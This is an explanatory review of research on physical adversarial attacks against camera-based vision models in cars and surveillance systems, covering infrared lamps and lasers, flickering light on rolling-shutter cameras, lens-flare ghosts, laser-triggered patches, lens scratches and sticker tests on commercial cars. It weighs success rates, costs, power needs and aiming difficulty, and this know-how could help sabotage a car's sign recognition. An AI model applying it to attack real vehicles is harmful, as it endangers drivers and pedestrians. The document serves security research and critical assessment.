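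Arranging many squares gives the attacker more control than using a single circle, so the attacker can choose which wrong label the model gives. In the tests, a car drove towards the sign from 30 metres in daylight of about 1,000 lux. One pattern type made a classifier read a speed limit as a lower one in 99.4 per cent of frames at 10 km/h and 98.0 per cent at 30 km/h. At the same speeds, the classifier read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit in 96.3 and 84.5 per cent of frames, and a detector missed the sign in 79.8 and 85.7 per cent. These are the strongest driving results of the four studies. However, the whole approach takes only 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h, and the researchers scored frames cropped to the sign.

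The equipment cost less than $50, far below the price of the projectors that SLAP would need at a distance. The computer took about four minutes to design a pattern, and printing and placing it took less than a minute. An attacker without access to the target's outputs would have to design the pattern on a different classifier and rely on it working on the target too. In simulation at 10 lux, patterns transferred this way succeeded in about 56 to 77 per cent of cases.

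### Putting the lights on the sign or the target

Lights on the sign shine straight at the camera, so even weak ones can look very bright. Kühr and colleagues use a persistence-of-vision display, a set of spinning blades with LEDs that blur into a disc of light. The attacker can switch them on by remote control for a particular car. While the LEDs are off, the blades spin too fast for people to see clearly, and in most tests the models read the sign correctly.

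The disc works better from a distance. When a 30 cm display showed a full circle in front of a stop sign, ten of the 12 models failed in every frame at 20 metres, although one of those ten also made errors with the LEDs off. At five metres, only two of the 12 failed in more than a tenth of frames. A car travelling at town speed might therefore recognise the sign too late to stop, while a slower one could still stop in time. The display's position also mattered, as placing it over the letter S had almost no effect at five and ten metres.

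For the driving test, the researchers fixed a 15 cm display to a speed limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it from 30 metres at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, the share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 60 per cent for the most resistant of seven classifiers and from 74 to 98 per cent for one of the most vulnerable. They also built a version with visible LEDs, which caused errors in every frame from 5 to 20 metres with a blue, cyan or magenta disc. In this design, infrared conceals the attack but isn't the source of its strength.

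You and colleagues attack a different kind of model. An optical flow network compares two frames and estimates how far each point in the picture has moved, which helps a surveillance system or vehicle to find moving objects. The classical form of the problem assumes that a moving point keeps its brightness:

Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical movement, Iₓ and Iᵧ measure how brightness changes across the picture, and Iₜ is the change in brightness at one point over time. A flickering light changes Iₜ without any movement, which breaks the assumption. The researchers fixed nine infrared lights to a small plate on a track. They stopped the plate at each position while a genetic algorithm tried brightness settings, then trained a small network to produce each new setting from the previous one as the plate moved.

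The effect was modest. On a scale where 1 means that the model detects no movement, the flow network RAFT scored 0.82 without the attack and 0.92 with it, at one typical setting. The attack weakened as the plate sped up, with the score falling from 0.93 at 6 cm per second to 0.84 at 33 cm per second, or about 1.2 km/h. The camera was never more than 1.2 metres away. The experiment does not show that a car or a burglar could escape a real tracking system this way. The attacker would also have to rehearse in a copy of the place.

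### Does sunlight bring back the daylight limit?

Sunlight also washes out an infrared pattern, though at a higher light level than for a visible projector. About half the energy in sunlight at ground level is infrared, and part of that lies in the range that silicon sensors detect. A camera without an infrared filter records this light along with visible light.

In simulations, the lamp attack succeeded less often as the light level rose. Zimmer and colleagues based these simulations on measurements of the tint on a real sign at up to 6,000 lux. The success rate for making a classifier for German signs read a speed limit as the lowest one fell from 96 per cent at 10 lux to 92 at 2,000, 81 at 3,000 and 41 at 4,000. For making it read a stop sign as a speed limit, the rate fell from 76 per cent at 10 lux to 15 at 4,000. They treat 5,000 lux as a brightly lit outdoor scene, but that is well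 below the 18,000 lux that Lovisotto and colleagues give for a sunny day.

A rough calculation, again not taken from the studies, shows how much power the attack would need in brighter conditions. If the laser needs 226 milliwatts at 982 lux, it needs nearly 6 watts to keep the same contrast on a stop sign that receives 25,000 lux, but the laser in the experiments could produce only 1 watt. If the 12-watt lamp still works at 3,000 lux, the same sign would need a lamp of about 100 watts. Such a lamp is much easier to obtain than a visible-light projector that could do the same job, but its power supply and cooling would make it hard to hide in a bush. In dull weather, at 5,000 lux, a lamp of about 20 watts might be enough.

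Lux measures only visible light, so it is an incomplete guide to how difficult an infrared attack will be. Daylight contains far more near-infrared than ordinary LED lighting, which emits almost none, so an attack can be easier at 1,000 lux in a room than at 1,000 lux outdoors. Sato and colleagues found that they needed more laser power outdoors at night than indoors, even at similar light levels.

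The spinning display fails in daylight for another reason. The camera has to expose each frame for at least one full turn of the blades, or it records only part of the disc. In bright light the exposure may last a thousandth of a second, so the blades would have to turn 60,000 times a minute. Kühr and colleagues accept that this rules out bright daylight and describe the attack as one for dawn or night.

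### Who can still see it?

Drivers and pedestrians cannot see an infrared pattern, and a phone with a normal infrared-blocking filter would not record it. But any nearby camera without such a filter would, including many security cameras at night. Zimmer and colleagues rely on this when they use an infrared camera to line up the film. The target car's pictures also contain the pattern, though Sato and colleagues point out that cars generally do not show those pictures to the driver. If the car stores them, they could serve as evidence afterwards.

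The infrared source may not be completely invisible. Human sensitivity to light fades gradually, so a strong lamp just beyond the visible range can glow dull red when someone looks straight at it. The equipment is also in plain view unless the attacker hides it nearby, with a clear line of sight to the sign. Zimmer and colleagues' box measures about 10 by 10 by 20 cm, which they say would fit behind a bush or junction box. The display is more exposed because it hangs on the face of the sign, with a motor in the middle, and the attacker has to go to the sign to attach it.

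An infrared laser also puts bystanders' eyes at risk. The eye focuses near-infrared light onto the retina, but a person who sees no bright light does not blink or look away by reflex. Sato and colleagues note that 2.4 milliwatts, less than a laser pointer emits, is enough to change the picture, but their outdoor attacks used about 20 to 90 times as much. At 226 milliwatts, the intensity is only about 3 watts per square metre when the beam is 31 cm wide, but nearly 6,000 when it leaves the laser 7 mm wide, which is about six times the intensity of full sunlight. The danger is greatest close to the laser, for anyone who walks through the beam or bends down to look at the device. Both Zimmer and colleagues and Kühr and colleagues give eye safety as a reason for using lamps or LEDs instead.

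## Can light be timed and aimed at the camera of a moving vehicle?

Researchers have timed and aimed light at the cameras of moving vehicles in road tests, but only with detailed knowledge of the camera. A flickering light shone on a sign does not have to hit the lens, but it must be synchronised with the camera's shutter. In the most careful test of this method, the vehicle went no faster than about 30 km/h. A laser aimed into the lens has worked from 50 metres away, but the attacker must keep the beam on a target that can be less than a centimetre wide.

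### How flickering light leaves stripes

A camera with a rolling shutter starts exposing the top row of the image first, the next row a few microseconds (millionths of a second) later, and so on to the bottom. Every row collects light for the same length of time, but because the rows start at different times, a light that flickers fast enough reaches some rows more than others and creates horizontal stripes in the image. A person sees steady light, because human eyes cannot follow flicker above roughly 50 to 90 cycles per second.

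The camera that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked makes a convenient example. It has 1,088 rows and starts a new one every 30 microseconds, so one pass takes 32.6 milliseconds, almost all of the 33.3 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. Suppose that each row collects light for 1,000 microseconds and that a lamp flashes for 500. The flash reaches every row that is collecting light at some point while the lamp is on:

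rows in the stripe ≈ (exposure time + flash time) ÷ row delay = (1,000 + 500) ÷ 30 = 50

The stripe takes up about 5 per cent of the image's height and fades at both edges, where the rows received only part of the flash. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (*They See Me Rollin'*, 2021) derived a slightly more exact version of this relation that closely matched the stripes they measured on a webcam and a surveillance camera.

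A longer exposure makes the stripe wider and fainter. At 4,000 microseconds, or 1/250 of a second, the same flash spreads over 150 rows and lasts for only an eighth of each row's exposure instead of half. With Guo and colleagues' lens, a sign 75 cm high covers only about 150 rows at 20 metres. At 1,000 microseconds, the exposure blurs the lamp's pattern over 33 rows, which leaves room for four or five distinct stripes on the sign. At 4,000 microseconds, the blur covers 133 rows, nearly the whole sign, and almost no pattern remains.

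For each pixel, the recorded image is

I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_att(x, y) · g(y)

Here I_amb is the picture in ordinary light, and I_att is the picture under the attacker's lamp alone at full power. The term g(y), between 0 and 1, is the lamp's average output while row y was collecting light. The attacker controls only g, which is the same across each row, so every pattern consists of horizontal stripes. If the lamp lights an object, the stripes' contrast also depends on the ratio of lamplight to daylight, as it does for a projector.

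### Why the stripes drift

If the lamp repeats its pattern every 33.0 milliseconds while the camera takes a frame every 33.3, each frame begins 0.3 milliseconds later in the pattern than the one before, and the stripes shift by about 11 rows. They cross a sign 150 rows high in less than half a second. As they move, the recognition model may give one wrong label, then another, then the right one.

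Such an unstable error is much less useful to an attacker, who needs the same wrong label in most frames for a second or more to make the car act on a false sign. A running majority vote like the one Lu and colleagues proposed might discard the error. Guo and colleagues add that a vehicle could treat rapidly changing labels as a fault and stop safely or return control to the driver.

To stop the drift, the attacker has to repeat the pattern at the camera's frame rate, though small errors are harmless. In an example from Köhler and colleagues, a camera running at 30.0025 frames per second instead of 30 would move the stripes by only about three rows per second. But even with the rate matched, the attacker does not know when each frame starts, so the stripes stand still at an unknown height in the image.

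The car's movement causes a separate problem, because the sign changes size and position in the image as the car approaches. A sign 75 cm high grows from about 94 rows at 32 metres to 300 rows at 10 metres, and it also moves up the image. Stripes that stay still in the image therefore slide across the sign. To keep them in place on the sign, the attacker has to track the car's position continuously and stretch and shift the pattern to match.

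### Flickering light on an object

In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues lit household objects with coloured LEDs and photographed them with a phone. They designed a flicker that works on average over random starting moments, rather than trying to synchronise the lamp with the camera. This is expectation over transformation with timing as one more variable. The attack was white-box and targeted a standard image classifier.

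At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, the classifier labelled a coffee mug "perfume" in 84 per cent of 167 photographs taken from various angles and distances. At 1/750 of a second the rate was 72 per cent of 194 photographs, and at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second the attack stopped working. The attacker cannot choose just any wrong label, because stripes can imitate only some objects. Even among labels chosen because they were easy to reach, the success rate in simulation ranged from 99 per cent for getting the mug labelled as perfume to 35 per cent for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars.

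Sayles and colleagues expect an attacker to use the method in low light or controlled indoor lighting, for example by taking over a smart bulb near a doorbell camera. That setting seems right. They photographed still objects and scored each photograph separately, so their results do not show whether the wrong label would last through a video.

Guo and colleagues built a system called GhostStripe to make the effect last. Flickering LEDs near a road sign shine on its face, and a range finder beside the road measures the distance to the approaching car. A computer uses that distance to work out which rows of the image the sign occupies and adjusts the flicker accordingly. The attacker must know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and how its exposure responds to daylight. The attacker also needs a copy of the recognition model, or at least a way to run images through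 it and see its confidence scores.

This version can make the model misread the sign, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the model gives. To choose the label, the attacker must know when each frame starts, which Guo and colleagues learn from a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire. Someone would have to install the sensor in the target car, and the researchers suggest that a dishonest garage could do it. An attacker with that access has many easier ways to sabotage the car, so the version without the sensor is the more realistic threat.

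For the road test, the team mounted the camera behind a car's windscreen and drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, on partly cloudy days between 9 am and 5 pm. The whole sign was in the camera's view from 32 metres away down to 10. The table gives averages over the runs for patterns designed with full knowledge of the model. The last column shows the share of frames that received the most common wrong label or, where the attacker knew when each frame started, the label the attacker chose.

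| Control over the flicker | Frames misread | Frames with one particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None, pattern repeats freely | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Matched to the frame rate, car tracked | 81.5% | about 50% |
| Matched to the start of each frame, car not tracked | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Matched to the start of each frame, car tracked | at least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

Without control, the model still misclassified more than half the frames, but the errors were spread over many labels. Tracking the car made a large difference. Guo and colleagues' headline rates of 94 and 97 per cent come from the best single runs. In its worst run, the full system produced the chosen label in 56.6 per cent of frames. The full system's average was almost the same, at 82.4 per cent, when the attacker could see only the model's outputs.

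The team also drove at about 20 and 30 km/h and found no clear effect of speed. Distance mattered more. When the sign first came into view, the model gave the chosen label in only 46.7 per cent of frames, but within 25 metres the rate stayed above 80 per cent.

These are strong results for a moving car, but they have limits. The researchers tested the attack on a sign classifier they had trained themselves. The attack barely affected the detector that finds the sign, so it can make a car misread a sign but not miss it. In a stationary test at 16 metres, patterns designed without knowledge of the model's internals fooled the classifier in 81.9 per cent of frames on a stop sign but in none on a yield sign. The system can follow only one car at a time. The team did not test how a car would respond to a wrong label, because they knew of no publicly available driving software that acts on the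 signs it reads.

Guo and colleagues give no lux value for the road test, so it is hard to say how bright daylight can be before the attack fails. In indoor tests on a one-tenth scale model, brighter lamps weakened the attack. The researchers advise an attacker to avoid signs in direct sun, which they put at over 100,000 lux.

The attack also needs a short exposure. On the scale model, exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter worked at every distance, 1/500 worked up to the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and 1/250 never produced the label the attacker chose. Köhler and colleagues found that a surveillance camera automatically set its exposure to 32 microseconds on a sunny day and 200 on a cloudy one, and exposures in the dark are far longer. So the stripes are sharp by day but washed out by sunlight, and at night, when they are bright, the longer exposure blurs them.

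Guo and colleagues reply that a vehicle camera needs exposures below 1/500 of a second anyway, to avoid motion blur. That is reasonable by day, but on an unlit road a camera may need a longer exposure, even if it causes some blur. Some automotive cameras with HDR fusion also take a long exposure so that LED traffic lights, which also flicker, do not appear dark.

### Light sent into the lens

Köhler and colleagues aimed a flickering laser directly at eight cameras, including webcams, home security cameras and a phone. It left stripes in the images from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter but failed on the one with a global shutter, which exposes every row at once. The stripes change the picture less than blinding the camera does. In one comparison, a basic alarm for sudden image changes caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 per cent of the stripe attacks.

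The attacker in this study cannot see the camera's picture, so the stripes land at random heights and cannot be aimed at a particular object. The researchers recorded stripes in a nearly dark enclosure and pasted them onto driving and surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones with the same total light. Their main result is that an attacker can hide up to 75 per cent of the objects a detector would have found. At the most favourable setting, the rate reached 90 per cent for the fast detector SSD and 65 per cent for the slower Faster R-CNN.

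However, no vehicle moved in these tests, and adding the stripes afterwards assumes that the laser hits the lens every time. It also leaves out the camera's response to a bright beam, which may make it shorten its exposure or lose focus. Guo and colleagues report that the stripes noticeably delayed braking for pedestrians and cyclists, which is some evidence of a system-level effect, but only in a driving simulator.

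*GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) uses lens flare to put a whole picture into the camera's image, such as a stop sign that is not there. Without flare, the projector would have to stand in front of the spot where the false object should appear. When strong light enters a lens, a small part of it bounces between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere on the sensor as a pale polygon, called a ghost. The ghost appears on the opposite side of the image centre from the light source, and its distance from the centre is proportional to the source's, so the attacker can calculate where to put the projector. Because a projector sends out many differently coloured beams, the ghost can contain a picture. The camera also shortens its exposure in response to the bright light, which lets the ghost stand out.

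The attacker needs a camera of the same type to measure how its ghosts behave, and does better with full knowledge of the classifier. Success reached 100 per cent at short distances but fell sharply further away, because the projector's beam spreads and fewer of its pixels enter the lens. With a long zoom lens on the projector, a ghost could hold 32 by 32 projector pixels at one metre. By Man and colleagues' formula, that falls to 8 by 8 at four metres and about 3 by 3 at ten. At 50 metres the ghost would be smaller than a single projector pixel, so it could be a spot of colour but not a picture. A projector beside the road could hardly draw a convincing false sign for an approaching car this way.

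A plain stripe of colour may be enough to fool a traffic light recognition system, because the light takes up little of the image and the system reads it by its colour. According to Guo and colleagues, the attack in *Rolling Colors* (2022) aims a laser at the lens to lay a stripe of a single colour over the traffic light in the picture. The pulses follow the camera's frame timing, but the attacker does not know when each frame starts, so cannot control exactly where the stripe falls. Bhupathiraju, Sato and others, who developed the infrared laser attack on signs, also studied laser attacks on traffic light recognition in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (2024).

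### A laser that activates a patch

An ordinary patch affects every car that passes, so somebody is more likely to notice it. *TPatch* (2023) introduced a patch that stays harmless until the attacker triggers it with ultrasound. The sound disturbs the camera's image stabiliser, and the resulting distortion in the picture activates the patch. But the sound carried only about seven metres, the transmitter measured 30 by 30 cm, and the average success rate for hiding and appearing attacks was 59 per cent.

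*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) replaced the ultrasound with a laser. The attacker places the patch in advance and later sends laser pulses into the camera lens of one chosen car. The pulses leave a coloured stripe across the image, and the patch and stripe together fool the detector. This is a sensible design because the printed patch supplies the fine detail, so the laser only has to add a band of colour.

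A real laser stripe is less clean than a simulated one because light scatters inside the lens and adds ripples that change with the angle of the beam. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by subtracting frames recorded with the laser off from frames with it on, and used the result when designing the patch. In digital tests on one detector and one classifier, a patch designed with TPatch's method succeeded in 15.2 per cent of cases. Designing the patch and stripe together raised the rate to 41.8 per cent, and including the measured scatter raised it to 94.4 per cent. The tests applied the same kind of measured stripe, so the increase shows that scatter matters, but not that a real laser would succeed 94 per cent of the time.

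In the first physical tests, the car stood still about 30 metres from the laser. Liu and colleagues report average success rates of 99.8 per cent for hiding an object, 88.4 for making one appear and 90.3 for changing one into another, across four cameras and three detectors. These averages include recordings with the laser off, which count as successes if the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the figures in their table average about 79 per cent for making an object appear and 84 for changing it. The camera makes a large difference. An attack to make an object appear to one detector worked in 97.3 per cent of frames with a dashcam but only 23.3 per cent with a phone.

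The best-known result, an average success rate of 91.9 per cent at 50 metres, comes from a car approaching the patch at only 5 km/h in light of about 511 lux. The average covers only hiding and appearing attacks designed for the detector under test, and only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300, or 2.3 metres of driving. Over the best 150 frames, hiding still averages 98 per cent, but appearing falls from 83 to 44 per cent. Attacks that changed one object into another reached 68.7 per cent over the best 50 frames.

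The patch may also contribute less to the hiding results than it seems to. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stop sign is easy to hide because the green laser destroys its red colour, so the stripe might hide many signs without the patch.

The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car when a run begins. The patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera, and in the stationary tests the attack had almost no effect beyond 12 metres, because a patch 60 cm wide became too small in the image. The braking distance at 50 km/h is about 14 metres, scaled down from Zhao and colleagues' figure, so a car at that speed would normally have detected a stop sign and started to brake before the patch could hide it. An appearing attack might still cause sudden braking at close range.

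The design assumes that the attacker owns a camera of the same model and knows which recognition model the car uses. Without knowing the recognition model, the attacker depends on black-box transfer. In the moving tests, hiding attacks transferred to other detectors in 68 to 100 per cent of the best 50 frames. Appearing attacks were unreliable, and patches designed on either YOLO detector never worked on Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate timing is difficult without feedback from the camera. A wider stripe is more likely to cover the patch, but it may disturb the whole detection system and give the attack away.

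The only complete system they tested was a small robot, much simpler and slower than a car, programmed to halt at stop signs. All three kinds of attack succeeded against it more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

### How hard is it to hit the lens?

The following figures are calculated, not measured. From 50 metres away, a lens 1 cm wide spans 0.2 milliradians, about a hundredth of a degree. A car at 50 km/h covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108 frames. If the attacker stands three metres to the side of the camera's path, the lens moves sideways across the attacker's view by nearly 3 cm between frames at 50 metres, and by about 13 cm at 10 metres. The lens therefore looks larger as the car comes closer, but becomes much harder to follow.

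A person or a motorised mount can follow smooth movement, but vibration is less predictable, and a narrow beam tolerates little of it. Liu and colleagues aimed a spot 1.2 cm wide at a lens 0.5 cm wide. They found that the stripe kept its brightness while the spot covered the whole lens, and dimmed in proportion to the area covered when the spot covered only part. The lens can therefore move 3.5 mm in any direction from the centre of the spot before the stripe starts to fade, and a bump in the road can easily shift a camera further than that. Dimming matters in this attack because the patch works best within a limited range of brightness.

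A wider beam is easier to aim but spreads its power over a larger area. A beam 10 cm across would allow an error of nearly 5 cm in any direction. However, it would need about 70 times the power to give the lens as much light as the 1.2 cm spot, or close to 5 watts instead of the 70 milliwatts used in the driving tests. Even 70 milliwatts is 14 times the output of the laser pointers that Köhler and colleagues tried. A windscreen camera usually sits within about half a metre of the driver's head, so a beam that misses could hit the driver's eyes and injure them. A visible green beam would also reveal the attack.

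Liu and colleagues tested aiming on a closed road. One person followed an approaching car by hand through a telescope fixed to the laser, using a method from *Rolling Colors*. They ran 20 trials at each speed. In a separate test, they drove towards the patch at up to 50 km/h and counted every usable frame between 15 metres and 1 metre away, not just the best run of frames. The table combines both tests, and a dash means they report no result.

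| Speed (km/h) | Aiming success | Hiding attack | Appearing attack | Changing one object into another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6% | – | – | – |
| 10 | 92.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 80.7% | – | – | – |
| 20 | 65.3% | 100% | 76.0% | 61.3% |
| 30 | – | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 40 | – | 90.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| 50 | – | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

At 20 km/h the laser hit its target about two thirds of the time in the aiming test, yet the sign vanished in all 75 frames of the patch test. Distance probably explains the difference. Each aiming trial lasted about ten seconds, in which a car covers 14 metres at 5 km/h but 56 at 20 km/h, so the faster cars came right up to the laser, where tracking is hardest. In the patch test the laser stood about 35 metres beyond the patch, and the car never came much closer to it than that. The aiming test therefore mixes the effects of speed and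 distance, and it does not show how well a person could aim at a car doing 50 km/h.

The patch results at 50 km/h are better evidence on that point, but they rest on 25 frames, about one second of driving. The results also vary in ways that speed does not explain, since the appearing attack did better at 10 km/h than its average over the best 150 frames at 5 km/h. The general decline with speed is believable, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to less accurate aiming, but the exact percentages could easily change in another set of runs.

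Other studies leave the aiming problem unsolved. Man and colleagues and Köhler and colleagues both assume that the attacker can track the camera. Köhler's team refers to an automated tracking system that other researchers built for attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Such a system might follow a car better than a person with a telescope, but the attacker would have more equipment to hide. GhostStripe avoids the aiming problem because its light falls on a stationary sign. Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both drove real cars, so their results include the effects of ordinary vibration, but neither team measured those effects separately or compared smooth roads with rough ones.

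He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, describe an attack that doesn't require the attacker to time or aim a light. The attacker makes a small, carefully placed scratch on the lens or its protective cover and then leaves. When headlights or a bright reflection shine through the scratch, they produce a streak in the image that misleads a depth-estimation model. On recorded driving scenes, the streak made vehicles seem up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent further away, and real scratched covers also caused substantial errors in tests. The scratch can take effect whenever suitable lights appear in the right place, but the attacker cannot choose the moment. Making the scratch also requires time alone with the vehicle, so the attack cannot be carried out from a distance.

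## How often must an attack succeed before a car misses a sign?

To hide a sign from a car, an attack usually has to work almost continuously from when the car could first read the sign until it is too late to stop. Three of the four commercial cars that researchers have tested keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so one brief failure can undo the attack. The same memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because a brief success may be enough.

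### Why an average rate misleads

Researchers usually average the per-frame success rate over a whole approach, so a frame taken at 40 metres counts as much as one taken at 15. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how success varies with distance, which this average hides. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published sticker attacks, stood them beside a road and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4. The table gives their results for Eykholt and colleagues' stickers against the YOLOv2 detector.

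| Distance | Plain sign detected | Stickered sign detected | Counted as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The stickers' average success rate is 35 per cent across the four distance bands where the detector could find a plain stop sign. The average across all nine bands is 71.2 per cent, but that overstates the stickers' effect because it includes distances beyond 20 metres, where the detector could not find a plain sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

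Wang, Luo and colleagues then fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had tracking, planning and control software, and approached the sign at 40, 48 or 56 km/h. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's steering and braking changed its next inputs. The researchers ran five combinations of attack and detector ten times at each speed, and the car never crossed the stop line. In each case it registered the sign while it still had room to stop. At 48 km/h, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres away YOLOv3 still detected a sign altered by Zhao and colleagues' method in 90.4 per cent of frames.

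The researchers traced part of the problem to how attackers design their patterns. Expectation over transformation trains a pattern on many simulated sizes of the sign, and earlier designers gave every size equal weight. A real approach does not. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = c · L ÷ D

where c is the camera's focal length. If the car travels at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames N at each image size follows

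dN/ds = η · c · L ÷ (v · s²)

As a car approaches a sign, its camera records about four times as many frames in which the sign is about 50 pixels wide as frames in which it is about 100 pixels wide. SysAdv, a new method, gives the smaller sizes more weight to match. It also concentrates on the stretch of road where the car can already detect the sign and still has room to stop.

With SysAdv, the car ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of runs on average, up from zero. The overall per-frame success rates rose much less. For example, the rate for FTE, an attack published by Jia and others in 2022, rose from 53.3 to 70.4 per cent against YOLOv3. Attacks with similar per-frame rates can affect the car very differently. The stickers in the table had a rate of 71.2 per cent but never made the car run the sign, while the redesigned FTE pattern did so in 40 per cent of runs at 40 km/h and in every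 run at 48 km/h.

These results come from ten simulated runs per speed, with patterns designed for the detector under test. Stop signs may also be harder to attack than some other targets. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs when used unchanged, and in 82 per cent after it was redesigned.

### What tracking adds

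Driving software rarely acts on a single detection. A typical tracker starts to follow an object only after detecting it in H frames in a row, and drops it only after missing it in R frames in a row. A hiding attack therefore only has to prevent a run of H detections if tracking hasn't started, but has to cause a run of R misses once it has, which is usually much harder.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested tracker settings from two open driving systems and a research paper, with H at 3 or 4 and R between 5 and 40. At 56 km/h, the original FTE pattern made the car run the sign in 18 per cent of trials on average, and the SysAdv version did so in 98 per cent. The original pattern worked only when the car braked gently. At that speed, the car needs 36 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3.4 m/s², but only about 20 if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², so a car that brakes hard has more time to detect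 the sign.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that drops an object after 60 missed frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second. If each frame is independent, even an attack that fools the detector in 99 per cent of frames has only a 55 per cent chance of fooling it in 60 in a row. The paper instead proposes attacking the tracker by shifting the detected box slightly for a few frames, so that the tracker calculates that the object is moving away and follows it in the wrong direction. In tests on 20 video clips, this took two to three frames on average. But the attacker has to control where the false box appears, which takes far more precision than making a sign disappear.

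### Sticker attacks on four commercial cars

Simulators and open software only approximate the systems that people buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on cars from several leading brands. They tested four unnamed car models from 2023 and 2024, and estimate that these represent at least 33.2 per cent of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

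The researchers chose the sticker methods of Eykholt and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, along with FTE. At the time, these were the only hiding attacks shown to transfer to black-box models in the physical world. Because the cars' own models are secret, the researchers designed the stickers using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

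The tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, at light levels of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. A car approached the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h), and the attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. The researchers repeated each combination of car, sign and attack three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

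Those two figures differ partly because the original papers mostly counted frames, while the new study counted whole approaches to a sign. An attack that succeeds in half the frames leaves the car plenty of chances to read the sign, so the same attack could easily score near zero in the new test. The comparison still shows that the older figures are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform.

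Three runs per combination is also a very small sample. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 combinations may have a moderate effect that the tests missed. It is unlikely that many do, because all 84 runs failed.

The two successes show that an attacker can design a sticker using a public model and reliably hide a stop sign from a commercially available car in full daylight. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that this car was more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the academic models in earlier studies. However, an attacker would have to know which car to target. The original FTE paper had also reported success against a commercial system, but the wider test shows that this result does not generalise.

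### Cars that remember signs

The researchers found an unexpected reason why the attacks did so badly. When they showed each of the four cars a stop sign for one to three seconds and then hid it, three were still displaying the sign 60 seconds later.

They call this spatial memorization. The car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position or otherwise finished reacting to the sign. In tracker terms, R no longer has a limit, so missed frames alone never cause the car to delete a stored sign.

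It is sensible for a car to store the signs it detects, since a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies. Storing signs also changes an attacker's chances. Suppose an attack fails completely during the first half of an approach and works perfectly during the second, for an average success rate of 50 per cent. A hiding attack with this pattern always fails, because the car stored the real sign during the first half, while an appearing attack always works, because the car stores the false sign during the second.

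Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this into two formulas. The car can read the sign over a distance d, which it covers at speed v. The researchers divide d into n equal segments and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each segment i. The car needs a minimum time t to store a detected sign, and it travels a distance vt in that time. It therefore has d ÷ (vt) opportunities to store the sign over the whole distance, or d ÷ (nvt) in each segment.

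A hiding attack has to succeed at every opportunity, so the probabilities multiply:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every opportunity:

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for all n segments. SysHA is the probability that a hiding attack succeeds at the system level, and SysAA is the same probability for an appearing attack.

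If a car can read a sign from 25 metres away, travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and needs half a second to store a sign, it has five opportunities to store it, one in each 5-metre segment of the approach. A hiding attack that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in each segment hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. An appearing attack with the same rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.1⁵, or over 99.9 per cent. To hide the sign in 90 per cent of approaches, a hiding attack must succeed about 97.9 per cent of the time in each segment.

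If the car needs only a tenth of a second to store a sign, it has 25 chances to do so over the same distance, and hiding the sign becomes much harder.

| Success at each opportunity | Hiding, 5 opportunities | Hiding, 25 opportunities | Appearing, 5 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | under 0.1% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 7.2% | over 99.9% |
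| 95% | 77.4% | 27.7% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 60.3% | over 99.9% |

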